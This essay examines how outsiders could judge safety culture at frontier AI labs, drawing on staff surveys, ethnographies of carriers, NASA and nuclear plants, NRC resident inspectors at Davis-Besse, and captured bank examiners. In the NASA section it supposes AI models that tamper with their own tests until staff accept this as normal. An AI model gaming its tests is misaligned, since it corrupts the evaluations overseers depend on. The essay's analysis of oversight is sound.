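The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, includes staff survey results among its possible indicators of a healthy risk culture. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to promote such a culture under Measure 8.3. One indicator is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's safety framework. Others include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, reporting channels that staff use and managers act on, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities.

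An anonymous staff survey is a better test of safety culture than a written promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture because the company's framework promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. A survey could show whether xAI's employees believe that promise.

But the survey is only an example, and a company could instead choose an indicator that is easier to satisfy, such as reminding workers once a year about its whistleblower policy. If the company does run a survey, the measure does not specify the questions, the sample, a minimum response rate or what share of staff must feel comfortable. The company could survey 20 enthusiastic volunteers and report that they all felt comfortable raising concerns.

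Outsiders may see very little of the evidence. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to manage the risks, but the measure on risk culture does not require them to publish survey results. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what they send to the EU's AI Office. The code is also voluntary. Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview said the European Commission would begin enforcement on August 2, 2026.

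Outsiders can check some of the other indicators, such as whether a lab has a policy for raising concerns. OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* describes an anonymous 24-hour line, which the company introduced in April 2024, and names the teams that handle reports of possible violations. But outsiders would need someone inside the company to tell them how many people have used the line, what they reported and whether anything changed.

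### Surveys of AI company staff

Staff trust in internal channels matters because most people try those channels first. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first raised their concerns inside their organizations. If AI company staff behave similarly, a broken internal channel could keep most problems from reaching anyone outside.

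Little systematic evidence comes from the staff themselves. The questionnaire behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) went to companies, not to their employees. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a US government-commissioned report that relayed serious concerns from interviews with lab workers. Such interviews can show that some people are worried, but not how common the worry is unless the interviewers choose people at random. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research on workplace barriers that stop engineers from acting on their concerns. The researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey of a broader population of engineers.

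The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, worked with Coventry University to develop the closest thing to a safety-climate survey of the leading AI companies. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, channels for disclosure and how companies evaluate the concerns that staff raise. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its description of the survey doesn't include the number of participants or the response rate.

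A response rate would be hard to calculate because employees can reach the survey through an open link and nobody knows how many saw it but chose not to answer. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, and those who fear being caught may be less likely to, so the results could make the companies look worse or better than they are. The survey could still show which obstacles staff encounter, but not how common each one is.

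AIWI also has to keep out impostors without identifying real employees. It plans to control entry points to the survey, ask questions that only an insider would find easy, and look for contradictory answers. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but says in its FAQ that it monitors metadata on survey completion. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but an anxious employee could reasonably hesitate to take part. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, which protects them but could leave too few answers to describe any one company.

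AIWI has chosen not to compare or rank companies, and tells participants that making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt it. This probably makes the answers more honest, but outsiders can't use them to compare two labs.

### Who would have to run the survey

A survey of a known share of the workforce requires a complete list of staff, which only the company has. The company would have to give that list, including contractors, to an independent university, auditor or regulator. That body would invite everyone or a random sample, and managers would never see individual answers. It would also need to ask the same questions at every company, since small changes in wording can shift the results.

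Anonymity would solve only part of the problem. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves with outside reviewers if they benefit from a model's release or a rise in the company's market value. They may also worry about breaching confidentiality agreements, though managers can reduce that worry by explaining exactly what staff may tell the reviewers. But an engineer who owns shares still has a reason to give flattering answers, even anonymously, if she knows the company's score will be public.

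The survey would inform outsiders only if the company could not veto publication. Nuclear power is a poor model in this respect. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, owns the survey data from the 63 sites and shared them with the NRC under an agreement. The resulting study gives correlations but no scores for named plants. The IAEA's independent assessments also produce a report for the organization that requested them. These arrangements probably make plant managers more willing to take part, but people who live near a plant learn very little about it.

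Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to have access to staff interviews and to reassess safety culture periodically. They would let companies and auditors publish a summarized or redacted report, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators received the full version. A survey's public summary could safely include the exact questions, the number of people invited, the response rate and the distribution of answers at each company. None of this would reveal how to build a model, so a company would have little excuse for removing it. The summary would have to omit results for very small teams, because readers might work out who had complained.

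The full version should also include results by department. An auditor could use those results to decide whom to interview, and then compare the answers with the company's records. If 90% of staff report that managers respond to safety concerns, the log of concerns should contain the managers' responses.

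## Ethnographers inside hazardous organizations and AI labs

A log of concerns contains only what someone thought worth writing down, and people in interviews mostly mention what they think the interviewer wants to know. Ethnographers try to learn the rest by spending months or years among the people they study. They sit in on meetings, eat lunch with the staff, ask about what they have just seen, and write field notes, usually on the same day. Later they compare what people told them with what those people did.

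An ethnographer at an AI company might hear a manager say that no model ships until its safety tests are finished. A month later, she might watch his team approve an update while a test is still running, because everyone there regards small updates as exempt. The manager was sincere, but the exemption was so familiar to him that he never thought of it as an exception to the rule.

A long stay also makes it harder for people to perform for the observer, because few can keep up their best behaviour through six months of deadlines. But an ethnographer may see only one or two organizations in a year, and her description will be hard to turn into a ranking.

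### Aircraft carriers

In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents. One of them, the political scientist Todd La Porte, was a former Marine Corps pilot who got the team places on two US Navy aircraft carriers, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe following the two ships under four captains, through training and across the Pacific.

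Flight operations on the carrier were flatter and more argumentative than its steep formal hierarchy had led the team to expect. Officers from many units negotiated the next day's flying and rarely needed a direct order from above. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop operations at once if he saw a reason to. His superiors might criticize his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong. An AI company could easily copy that rule into its safety framework, but an ethnographer could find out whether a junior tester had ever used it and how her manager treated her the following week. Rochlin and colleagues do not report how often sailors used this authority.

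While an aircraft approaches the ship, many people talk at once over several channels. Little of it seems coherent to a newcomer, and someone visiting for an afternoon could put it down to poor discipline. With experience, the researchers realized that seasoned crew members were monitoring the chatter for anything that departed from the expected routine.

Outsiders could also have misread the ships' safety record. To stop a landing aircraft, sailors must set the four engines that control the cables across the deck to suit that aircraft. By April 1987 the Enterprise's crews had handled 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. But the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time. From the records alone, nobody could tell whether the crews seldom made mistakes or made many and caught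 them. On board, the researchers learned that as many as a dozen people might be listening for a wrong setting. An AI company's incident register could have the same gap if staff never log a misconfigured filter that a colleague fixes within ten minutes.

The team also saw a risk that an official result would not have shown. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training period, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. The crew succeeded, but only after the referees adjusted the evaluation to compensate. Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and the crew was openly unhappy with its performance. A company that shortened its testing before a release could likewise report truthfully that the model had passed.

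The article has its own bias, though an open one. The researchers chose carriers because they performed well, thanked the Navy as their "gracious host", and warned against cutting time at sea. Without a similar study of ships that had frequent accidents, it is hard to know which of the habits they admired kept the crews safe. By the Navy's figures, the number of naval aircraft destroyed each year fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, but aircraft and landing equipment also changed a great deal over that period.

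The political scientist Scott Sagan was much more critical of another part of the military in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used freedom-of-information requests to investigate why no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. He found repeated near misses, and secrecy and rivalries that kept the armed services from learning from them. An observer the Navy had welcomed aboard one of its best-run ships would not have seen these problems.

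### Nuclear plants

The anthropologist Constance Perin asked why nuclear plants keep having problems that their staff thought they had fixed. The plants' experts constantly monitor wide safety margins, look for the source of any trouble and recommend changes. Too often, a later event shows that the changes did not work or that nobody made them. In *Shouldering risks* (2005), Perin examines four events at three American plants through interviews with about sixty experts, and draws on her earlier field studies at eleven plants in the United States and abroad.

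Perin found that staff low in the hierarchy often had critical information but could not persuade their superiors that it was credible or relevant. A final report on an event might omit this information, since the people who dismissed it may also approve the report.

Perin's material also shows the limits of having an observer on site. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaks of a kind the industry had known about since 1990 ate through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's head. By the time workers found the damage in 2002, only a thin inner liner remained. No engineer had considered that deposits from the leaks could do this. An ethnographer at the plant would probably not have thought of it either, though she might have noticed how routine the leaks had become.

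The book relies mainly on people's accounts of past events, so its method is closer to very good interviewing than to watching people work. This approach is easier to copy. A researcher at an AI company could pick four incidents, interview everyone involved separately, and return a year later to check which promised repairs had been made. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters would be a good first case.

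### Looking for problems or for comfort in the NHS

Between 2005 and 2009, catastrophic failures of care went uncorrected at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust. Mary Dixon-Woods, who led the study of infection figures, was also on the team that then examined culture across the National Health Service. The team's paper, *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues, 2013), drew on more than 650 hours of observation, about 300 interviews, several surveys and the minutes of 71 boards.

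Almost everyone they interviewed was firmly committed to safe, high-quality care. If people in good and bad wards express the same commitment, hearing it barely helps to tell the wards apart, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. People differed in how they looked for information about their own organization.

In the pattern that Dixon-Woods and colleagues call problem-sensing, managers searched for weaknesses using more than the figures that regulators required. They listened to patients and staff, turned up on wards unannounced, and shadowed employees or briefly swapped jobs with them. When they found a problem, they tried to repair the system rather than merely discipline whoever was nearest to it. The other pattern, comfort-seeking, meant managing outside impressions and looking for reassurance that all was well. These managers used few sources and could dismiss critical staff as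 "whining". They also tended to blame poor care on frontline workers, who in turn blamed understaffing and bad systems, an explanation that interviews with managers alone would have missed.

Dixon-Woods and Martin report in *Organisational culture* that staff at the Mid Staffordshire trust submitted more than 900 incident reports about understaffing and other safety concerns, which managers neglected. The trust's leaders believed that it met the required standards. Staff came under pressure to move emergency patients through on time, or to make it look as if they had. The published waiting times available to an outsider would have reflected that pressure.

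At an AI company, the difference might show most clearly when test results look good. If a filter has blocked every test attack for a month, one safety lead might simply report the result to senior managers, while another might also ask a colleague to spend an afternoon attacking the filter without warning the people who run it. If the colleague can't get past the filter, both leads can write the same sentence in the next risk report. Even surprise tests like the second lead's could become a ritual. Dixon-Woods and Martin warn that unannounced visits don't replace acting on the findings, and that staff may come to see the visits as an empty gesture.

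The distinction fits what Westrum wrote about organizations and bad news, and it gives an observer something specific to watch for. The evidence is thinner than the 650-hour total makes it look, because the team spread those hours over seven cases. That is about 93 hours each, a little over two working weeks, and two of the cases were improvement programmes rather than single organizations. The overview also has room for little raw data, so readers have to trust how the researchers sorted what they saw. Staff surveys linked lower hospital death rates to a supportive climate, but the team did not report a similar test for problem-sensing.

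### NASA's paper trail

Some researchers have learned a lot about an organization's culture without entering it. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at the company that built the boosters had warned against launching in the cold. A presidential commission found that NASA had been flying with O-ring damage for years, and suggested in its report that managers had knowingly broken rules to stay on schedule.

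In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) explains that she initially thought NASA was the case of organizational misconduct she had been looking for. She picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations for close study. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the managers had been following NASA's rules.

She then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found a pattern she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage to the seals, analysed it, made a repair and saw the next shuttle return safely. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until flying with it was routine. The same could happen at an AI company whose models occasionally tampered with their tests. Staff would investigate, patch the problem and release the model, and after ten releases without incident they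 would see some tampering as normal.

Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and transcripts of 160 interviews in which government investigators had asked people individually about the launch decision and the history of the boosters. Nearly 60% of those people never testified before the commission. Vaughan told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*) that working engineers were under-represented at the hearings, a gap the interviews helped to fill.

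The first volume of the commission's report also misled her about the rules, and she found the error only by going back to the hearing transcripts and NASA's own procedures. In one transcript, a commission member did not understand a NASA manager's terminology, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Someone who obtained an AI company's internal messages could also misread a phrase such as "accepted risk", which might mean that a tired engineer had dismissed a problem or that a committee had spent a week considering it.

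In the last paragraph of her 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another accident because the causes she had identified were still in place. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth after a piece of foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing. Foam had been striking shuttles on every mission, and NASA had repeatedly accepted the risk. One correct prediction without a date is a weak, informal test of her explanation, but few studies of safety culture have passed any test. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls that after the accident NASA, which she had studied from a distance, gave her access and asked for her advice.

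AI companies probably produce even more written material than NASA did, because their staff work in chat channels, shared documents and code repositories. But that material would probably be less useful to a researcher than NASA's was.

| What Vaughan had | Why it helped | What an AI company might leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch | They recorded what engineers believed before anyone knew the outcome | Test reports and release approvals, in whatever form the company prefers |
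| NASA's written procedures | She could check alleged violations against the rules | Internal policies that may change with each generation of models |
| Separate interviews about the same decisions | She could compare the accounts | Nothing similar, unless an investigator or a court takes testimony |
| A public archive | NASA could not withdraw it, and other scholars can check her work | Files on the company's own servers |

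The archive existed because a disaster had become a political event and the commission had the power to demand documents. Vaughan obtained the risk assessments under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover a private company's own files. A comparable archive on an AI company would probably also become available only after a disaster.

### The town around a weapons laboratory

Hugh Gusterson studied Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California without access to its secret work or an archive like Vaughan's. He was a campaigner against nuclear weapons when he debated one of the lab's bomb designers and was shocked to find that he liked him. He became an anthropologist, moved to the town of Livermore and began a programme of "deep hanging out", as he told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*. His roommates often worked at the lab. He went to local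 churches, bars and a singles group, ate in the lab's cafeteria, and asked each interviewee to refer him to others. He kept this up for two and a half years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997).

Gusterson learned things that the laboratory probably would not have published. Many of the scientists were liberals, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. One had chosen to work on nuclear weapons rather than conventional ones because he thought conventional weapons actually killed people, while nuclear weapons saved lives by strengthening deterrence. MIT News reports that the scientists did not fear the weapons they built. Gusterson came to think that nuclear tests gave them reassurance as well as data. A designer predicted how a bomb would behave, saw the prediction come true, and felt in control of the bomb. Researchers who correctly forecast a new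 AI model's test scores may gain the same confidence, regardless of what the tests fail to measure.

Because of the secrecy, Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites* rests on interviews instead of participant observation, as Yee (1998) points out in a review. Gusterson could explain what made designers comfortable with their work, but he could not watch how a design meeting handled a doubtful safety device. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he writes that senior managers later told him the stockpile's reliability ultimately depended on scientists' expert judgement, which he could not observe either.

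An anthropologist could try the same thing around an AI company without asking permission. She could meet its employees through their flatmates, at parties and conferences, or after they leave for other jobs. The company would have no right to redact her book, though confidentiality agreements might keep people from discussing the subjects that interested her most.

### Researchers and reporters in AI labs

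Ethnographers have worked in AI laboratories since the 1980s. Diana Forsythe, whose papers are collected in *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), observed American laboratories that built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement from explicit rules. When asked about their work, the researchers talked about designing and building systems. Forsythe saw that they also spent much of their time on meetings, messages and keeping people and machines going, which they did not count as real work. If staff at today's AI companies see safety paperwork the same way, they may not mention it when an interviewer asks about their work.

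Florian Jaton spent more than two years in a European university laboratory for image processing and learned to program so that he could follow what people were doing. In *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021) he describes researchers who wanted a program to pick out the important parts of a picture. First they had to decide what counted as important. They gathered images, had online workers mark them, and judged the program against the marked images. The program's accuracy scores depended on all of those choices. A team that tests a frontier model for dangerous knowledge also has to choose the questions and decide which answers count as dangerous. An ethnographer could see which of these choices the team debated and which it made quickly because it was short of time.

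Both studies show that the method works on AI researchers, but they are weaker evidence about companies under pressure to release a product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, comes closer to studying that pressure. They interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development, and found that companies' policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Product launches took priority, ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies reward, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships these workers relied on. People who raised ethical problems took on considerable personal risk.

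This is direct evidence of decoupling in technology firms, but it comes only from ethics staff, who routinely meet resistance in their work. A product manager might have described the same launch differently, and an observer at the launch meeting could have compared the two accounts. The ethics staff also worked mostly on harms such as bias, and a company might be more careful or less careful with a dangerous-capability test.

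Reporters have occasionally got inside frontier AI companies. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews for a profile that *MIT Technology Review* published in 2020. She described the company as more secretive and competitive than its public image. In 2023 Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* spent weeks interviewing staff at Anthropic and sat in on product meetings before the company launched its model Claude 2. He had expected optimism but found a great deal of anxiety about what AI might do.

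Anxious staff could be doing careful or careless work, and Roose's readers could not tell which from the mood of the office. Both reporters also came for a story, and the staff knew it. None of these five works provides the kind of evidence the carrier researchers had, because none follows a frontier company's safety staff through several ordinary months, including the weeks when a test goes wrong and nobody outside hears about it.

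### Doubts about the observer

The team that an ethnographer joins may not resemble the rest of the company. The carrier researchers concentrated on flight operations. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, points out that these were only part of what the ship did. In the NHS, Dixon-Woods and colleagues found "bright spots" and "dark spots" within the same organization. Mountford's (2013) editorial on their study cites American data on deaths from six common diagnoses, which also suggest that a hospital can be excellent in one department and poor in another.

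Observing more teams helps if managers don't pick them. If two of a company's ten technical teams are careless, an observer who joins one team at random has an 80% chance of missing both. With three teams the chance falls to 47%, and with five to 22%. If managers choose the teams, the chance could stay close to 100% even if she visits several. A small sample also matters less when she finds something bad. One careless team with access to a powerful model could cause a disaster, even if the other nine are careful.

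Observers also come to like the people they study. Gusterson used to have bad dreams about nuclear war, but they stopped after he spent years among the designers and absorbed their ease with the bomb. He told Dreifus that an anthropologist who hasn't been changed by the culture hasn't done the fieldwork properly. He has a point, since someone who never finds a group's assumptions persuasive will have trouble explaining why sensible people hold them. But an observer who no longer finds those assumptions alarming may be a poor judge of whether they are dangerous. Inspectors who stay at one site can also come to share the assumptions of the people who work there.

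An ethnographer can sympathise with the people she studies and still judge them unfavourably. Vaughan cleared NASA's managers of misconduct on the three decisions she examined, but she also concluded that their ordinary way of working would produce another accident. Other scholars can check her finding on misconduct against the written rules. An ethnographer in an AI company would need a substitute for that check, such as a colleague outside the company who reads her notes as they arrive and asks why things that shocked her in the first month no longer appear in them by the sixth.

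A company can end an observer's visit at any time, and the observer knows this. After Hao's profile appeared, OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years. She kept reporting, and her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with many current and former employees. An ethnographer has more to lose than a journalist because she needs access to observe meetings. She could agree on the length of her stay in advance and insist on the right to say publicly if the company cut it short. Outsiders would then know that her observations were incomplete, just as a notice of redaction tells readers that text is missing.

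Confidentiality is probably the hardest problem. Good field notes contain names, offhand remarks and technical details, and in an AI company some of those details could help a competitor or someone who wanted to misuse a model. Staff will stop talking to an ethnographer who publishes her notes, but readers cannot check her conclusions without them. Removing names does not help much when the company has only one team working on bioweapons risks and everyone knows who runs it.

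Delaying publication would protect the people studied, and it suited Vaughan, whose book on the Challenger accident came out ten years after it. But a ten-year-old account of an AI company would be too old to show what its safety culture is like now. A better compromise might be for the ethnographer to leave her full notes with a university and let a second researcher read them and report whether they support what she published. Readers would still have to trust the two researchers, but neither would have worked for the company.

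## Resident inspectors and hired auditors

An ethnographer can stay at an AI company only as long as its managers allow it. The owner of an American nuclear plant cannot turn away resident inspectors, who are Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees working at the plant full time. In many other industries, a hired auditor visits for a few days and decides whether the company passes. Both arrangements have existed long enough for researchers and official inquiries to find out what inspectors and auditors miss, and what they notice but leave out of their reports.

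### A regulator's office inside the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once relied on inspectors from regional offices, who visited each operating plant about twice a month for two to five days at a time. After a trial in the mid-1970s, it decided to post an inspector at each site. It expected this to more than double inspectors' time on site for about 30% more money, according to Greher, Thompson and Slider's *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (1980). The NRC also considered putting someone in every control room around the clock, but thought this would add little benefit for the extra cost.

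Twenty resident inspectors took up posts in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and within months the NRC's commissioners had approved at least two residents for most sites. By 1981 every operating site had a resident, although tight budgets delayed the second resident at some sites (Lochbaum 2014, *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*). Plant owners told interviewers they liked the programme but would not say it made their plants safer.

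Resident inspectors have unusually good access. *Inspections* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a plant's owner to give them a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them, and "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. On an ordinary day, residents read operators' log entries, watch tests and repairs, check whether the plant has fixed known problems and ask employees about their safety concerns. The NRC publishes the inspection reports, and the owner has no right to remove findings it dislikes. An inspector with these powers at an AI company could look up last week's safety-filter failures without telling the team responsible for the filter.

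Congress worried from the start that residents would grow too close to the people they inspected. A House committee called some loss of objectivity a "natural outgrowth" of seeing the plant's staff more often than NRC colleagues. The second inspector was partly meant to address this, as was a limit on how long a resident could stay. The limit was three years at first and became five in 1981, when high mortgage rates made moving expensive. In the late 1990s the NRC planned to try seven, which would save money on relocation. The limit is now seven years, and the NRC also discourages residents from attending social events with plant employees.

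In practice, many plants have had the opposite problem. A plant was at least as likely to have an inspector who barely knew it as one who knew its managers too well. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, reported that senior residents had spent an average of 2.1 years at their current plant, and the other residents 1.4. Completed tours would have been longer, since these were still under way. But 22% of residents left the programme that year, and the NRC was filling posts with people who had not finished their training.

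### Davis-Besse

The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, one of the plants Constance Perin wrote about, during the years when leaks were corroding the steel head of its reactor. Cooling water escaped through cracked nozzles and evaporated, leaving behind boric acid that ate into the steel. By March 2002 the hole was the size of a pineapple, and all that remained beneath it was a lining not designed to hold the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months before the head failed.

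Two inquiries examined how the regulator had missed this: the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* and *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Both found that inspectors had seen plenty of signs.

| Sign | What inspectors could see | Why it raised no alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexplained loss of coolant | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after a repair in 1999, against about 0.06 in earlier years | The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute |
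| Boric acid on the air coolers | Staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, after rarely needing to before | The owner blamed a leaking valve, and cleaning became routine |
| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | Staff had changed them monthly, but now did so as often as daily, and found rust in them | NRC reports called the problem a distraction and noted that the owner was looking for the cause |
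| Red-brown deposits on the reactor head | A plant report with photographs in spring 2000 | The senior resident expected the owner to deal with them |

Industry reports had already considered in 1993 whether leaking nozzles could corrode a reactor head, and concluded that staff would notice the leak in time. The NRC agreed. Later tests suggested that the acid could corrode four inches of steel a year, but few people at the agency knew about them. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had training in this kind of corrosion, so the residents had access to the evidence but did not know what it meant.

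The senior resident also had a reason to trust the plant. A year earlier he had investigated a valve there after boric acid dissolved some of its nuts, one of them completely. He had reviewed the owner's plans to keep it from happening again and thought well of them. When he learned of deposits on the reactor head, he assumed that the same programme would deal with them, so he did not follow up or tell his supervisor.

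The programme did not deal with them. In April 2000 workers began washing the reactor head, but someone removed the equipment after one day, and the head went back on the reactor on schedule. A video showed large deposits still in place, but the plant's newsletter announced a successful cleaning. The plant's own quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence". They had relied on paperwork and had not looked at the head or the video.

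The NRC's headquarters depended on the company's account too. In the autumn of 2001, after other plants had found dangerous cracks, it wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time. FirstEnergy admitted that deposits hid some of the nozzles, but it showed officials still images of clean ones instead of the video that revealed how much red-brown material remained. The NRC had drafted an order to close the plant but let the plant run until mid-February. With two inspectors at the site, the agency could have asked for the video.

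Davis-Besse's good reputation made all this worse. NRC managers in the region were busy with three troubled plants, so they gave Davis-Besse less attention. For about a year it had one resident inspector instead of two. In 1999, when the symptoms were multiplying, it got 1,422 hours of inspection, against a regional average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites. The NRC went about two and a half years between inspections of the plant's system for fixing known problems. Inspectors who rarely examine a plant find few problems there, and the small number of findings then seems to justify leaving it alone.

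An outsider who read the NRC's published reports would have known even less. Five consecutive reports discussed the leakage in 1999, but in April 2000 the NRC adopted a system that kept minor issues out of its reports. The leak counted as minor because it was below the limit, so it disappeared from the reports while the hole was growing. FirstEnergy received green, the best possible rating, in every category until the hole was discovered.

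Both inquiries took place after the outcome was known, which makes the signs look more obvious than they were. A plant's staff may file several hundred problem reports a month, and GAO doubted that even a full team of inspectors would have pursued the relevant ones. But the residents' supervisor had been noting the clogged filters and coolers in his daily log for about three years. Someone with no knowledge of chemistry could have asked why they needed so much cleaning. At an AI company, an evaluator might notice that a safety filter restarts every night and that the team always says it is working on the problem. She would need to find out what passes through while the filter is down, and to know an outside specialist who could tell her whether it matters. The NRC's residents have not always had such help. Only 52% of those surveyed for a 2014 audit, which Lochbaum summarizes, said they got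 timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions.

The NRC has recently moved away from some of the lessons it drew. In March 2026 it announced an estimated 38% cut in routine inspection hours. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut by 25 years of improving performance. Every plant will keep at least two residents. But a team will now check each plant's system for fixing known problems every three years instead of every two, with two members instead of four, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The new interval is longer than the one the task force criticized at Davis-Besse. The NRC will also write up fewer minor findings. Residents will still follow up several problems a year at each plant and look for trends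 twice a year, so the cuts may do no harm. If they do, the public record will probably show few early signs of it.

### What the nuclear industry keeps to itself

After Three Mile Island, the plants' owners set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO, which owns the survey data from the 63 nuclear sites, sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to evaluate each plant. It has no legal authority over the owners, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) points out, but it holds them to broader and more demanding standards than the NRC's legal minimum.

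The political scientist Joseph Rees studied how this works without legal force. His book, *Hostages of Each Other*, draws on more than a hundred interviews and credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement after 1979. The title refers to the owners' belief that another serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business, which gave each a stake in its competitors' safety. INPO grades the plants and privately tells the companies' chief executives how they compare. An executive with a bad grade has to face other executives who understand what it means and whose businesses he is endangering.

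Secrecy makes this easier because engineers can describe a weakness to visitors from another plant without the press reporting it, and the visitors can be blunt. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, likewise gives each plant a confidential numerical rating after a peer review, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

The public may lose a lot from this secrecy. The campaign group Public Citizen obtained 56 INPO documents and compared them with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. According to the trade press article *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO raised in all eight areas evaluated. Public Citizen opposes nuclear power, and some of the gap must come from INPO's higher standards, since the NRC has no duty to report that a plant is merely good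 enough. Even so, INPO's teams evidently knew things about the plants that readers of the public assessments did not.

Peer pressure also had limits. In Rees's account, INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The company's leadership changed only after the NRC learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. Peer pressure seems to have worked best when there was also a regulator who could close a plant.

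AI companies could copy INPO's peer reviews of nuclear plants, and engineers from a rival lab would be very good at spotting a weak test. But they would also have a use for the lab's secrets, a problem INPO mostly avoided because American utilities in the 1980s tended to have regional monopolies. For the reviews to work, the labs would also need to believe that one company's catastrophe would ruin them all. Even if the reviews worked, the public would learn only that they had taken place, which would barely change an outsider's estimate of any one lab's safety culture.

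### Bank examiners who held back

The residents at Davis-Besse did not understand what they saw, whereas examiners the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed in the largest banks saw problems and said too little about them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described employees who were afraid to contradict their bosses, watered down findings until everyone could agree on them, and deferred to the banks. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

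Capture is an inspector's drift toward the interests of the organization she examines. If it can begin in three weeks, limiting postings to seven years, or even three, will not prevent it. The three-week figure was one person's impression, but it fits Beim's explanation, which focused more on how the New York Fed treated its own staff than on how long they had known the bankers. An examiner has little reason to write critical findings if she expects her boss to soften them.

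The New York Fed hired more specialists after the crisis, including the lawyer Carmen Segarra, who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and Jake Bernstein published extracts in ProPublica's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). In one, the senior Fed official at Goldman calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". His team then met Goldman's executives and questioned them only mildly about it. Afterwards, one examiner worried that if the team seemed critical, Goldman might stop telling them about such deals.

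Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to change that finding, she refused, and the New York Fed fired her seven months into her job. The Fed denied that her findings were the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. The recordings come from one side of a dispute, and her superiors may have read the same documents differently. The examiner's worry about Goldman's goodwill is harder to dismiss, because nobody was speaking for the benefit of an audience.

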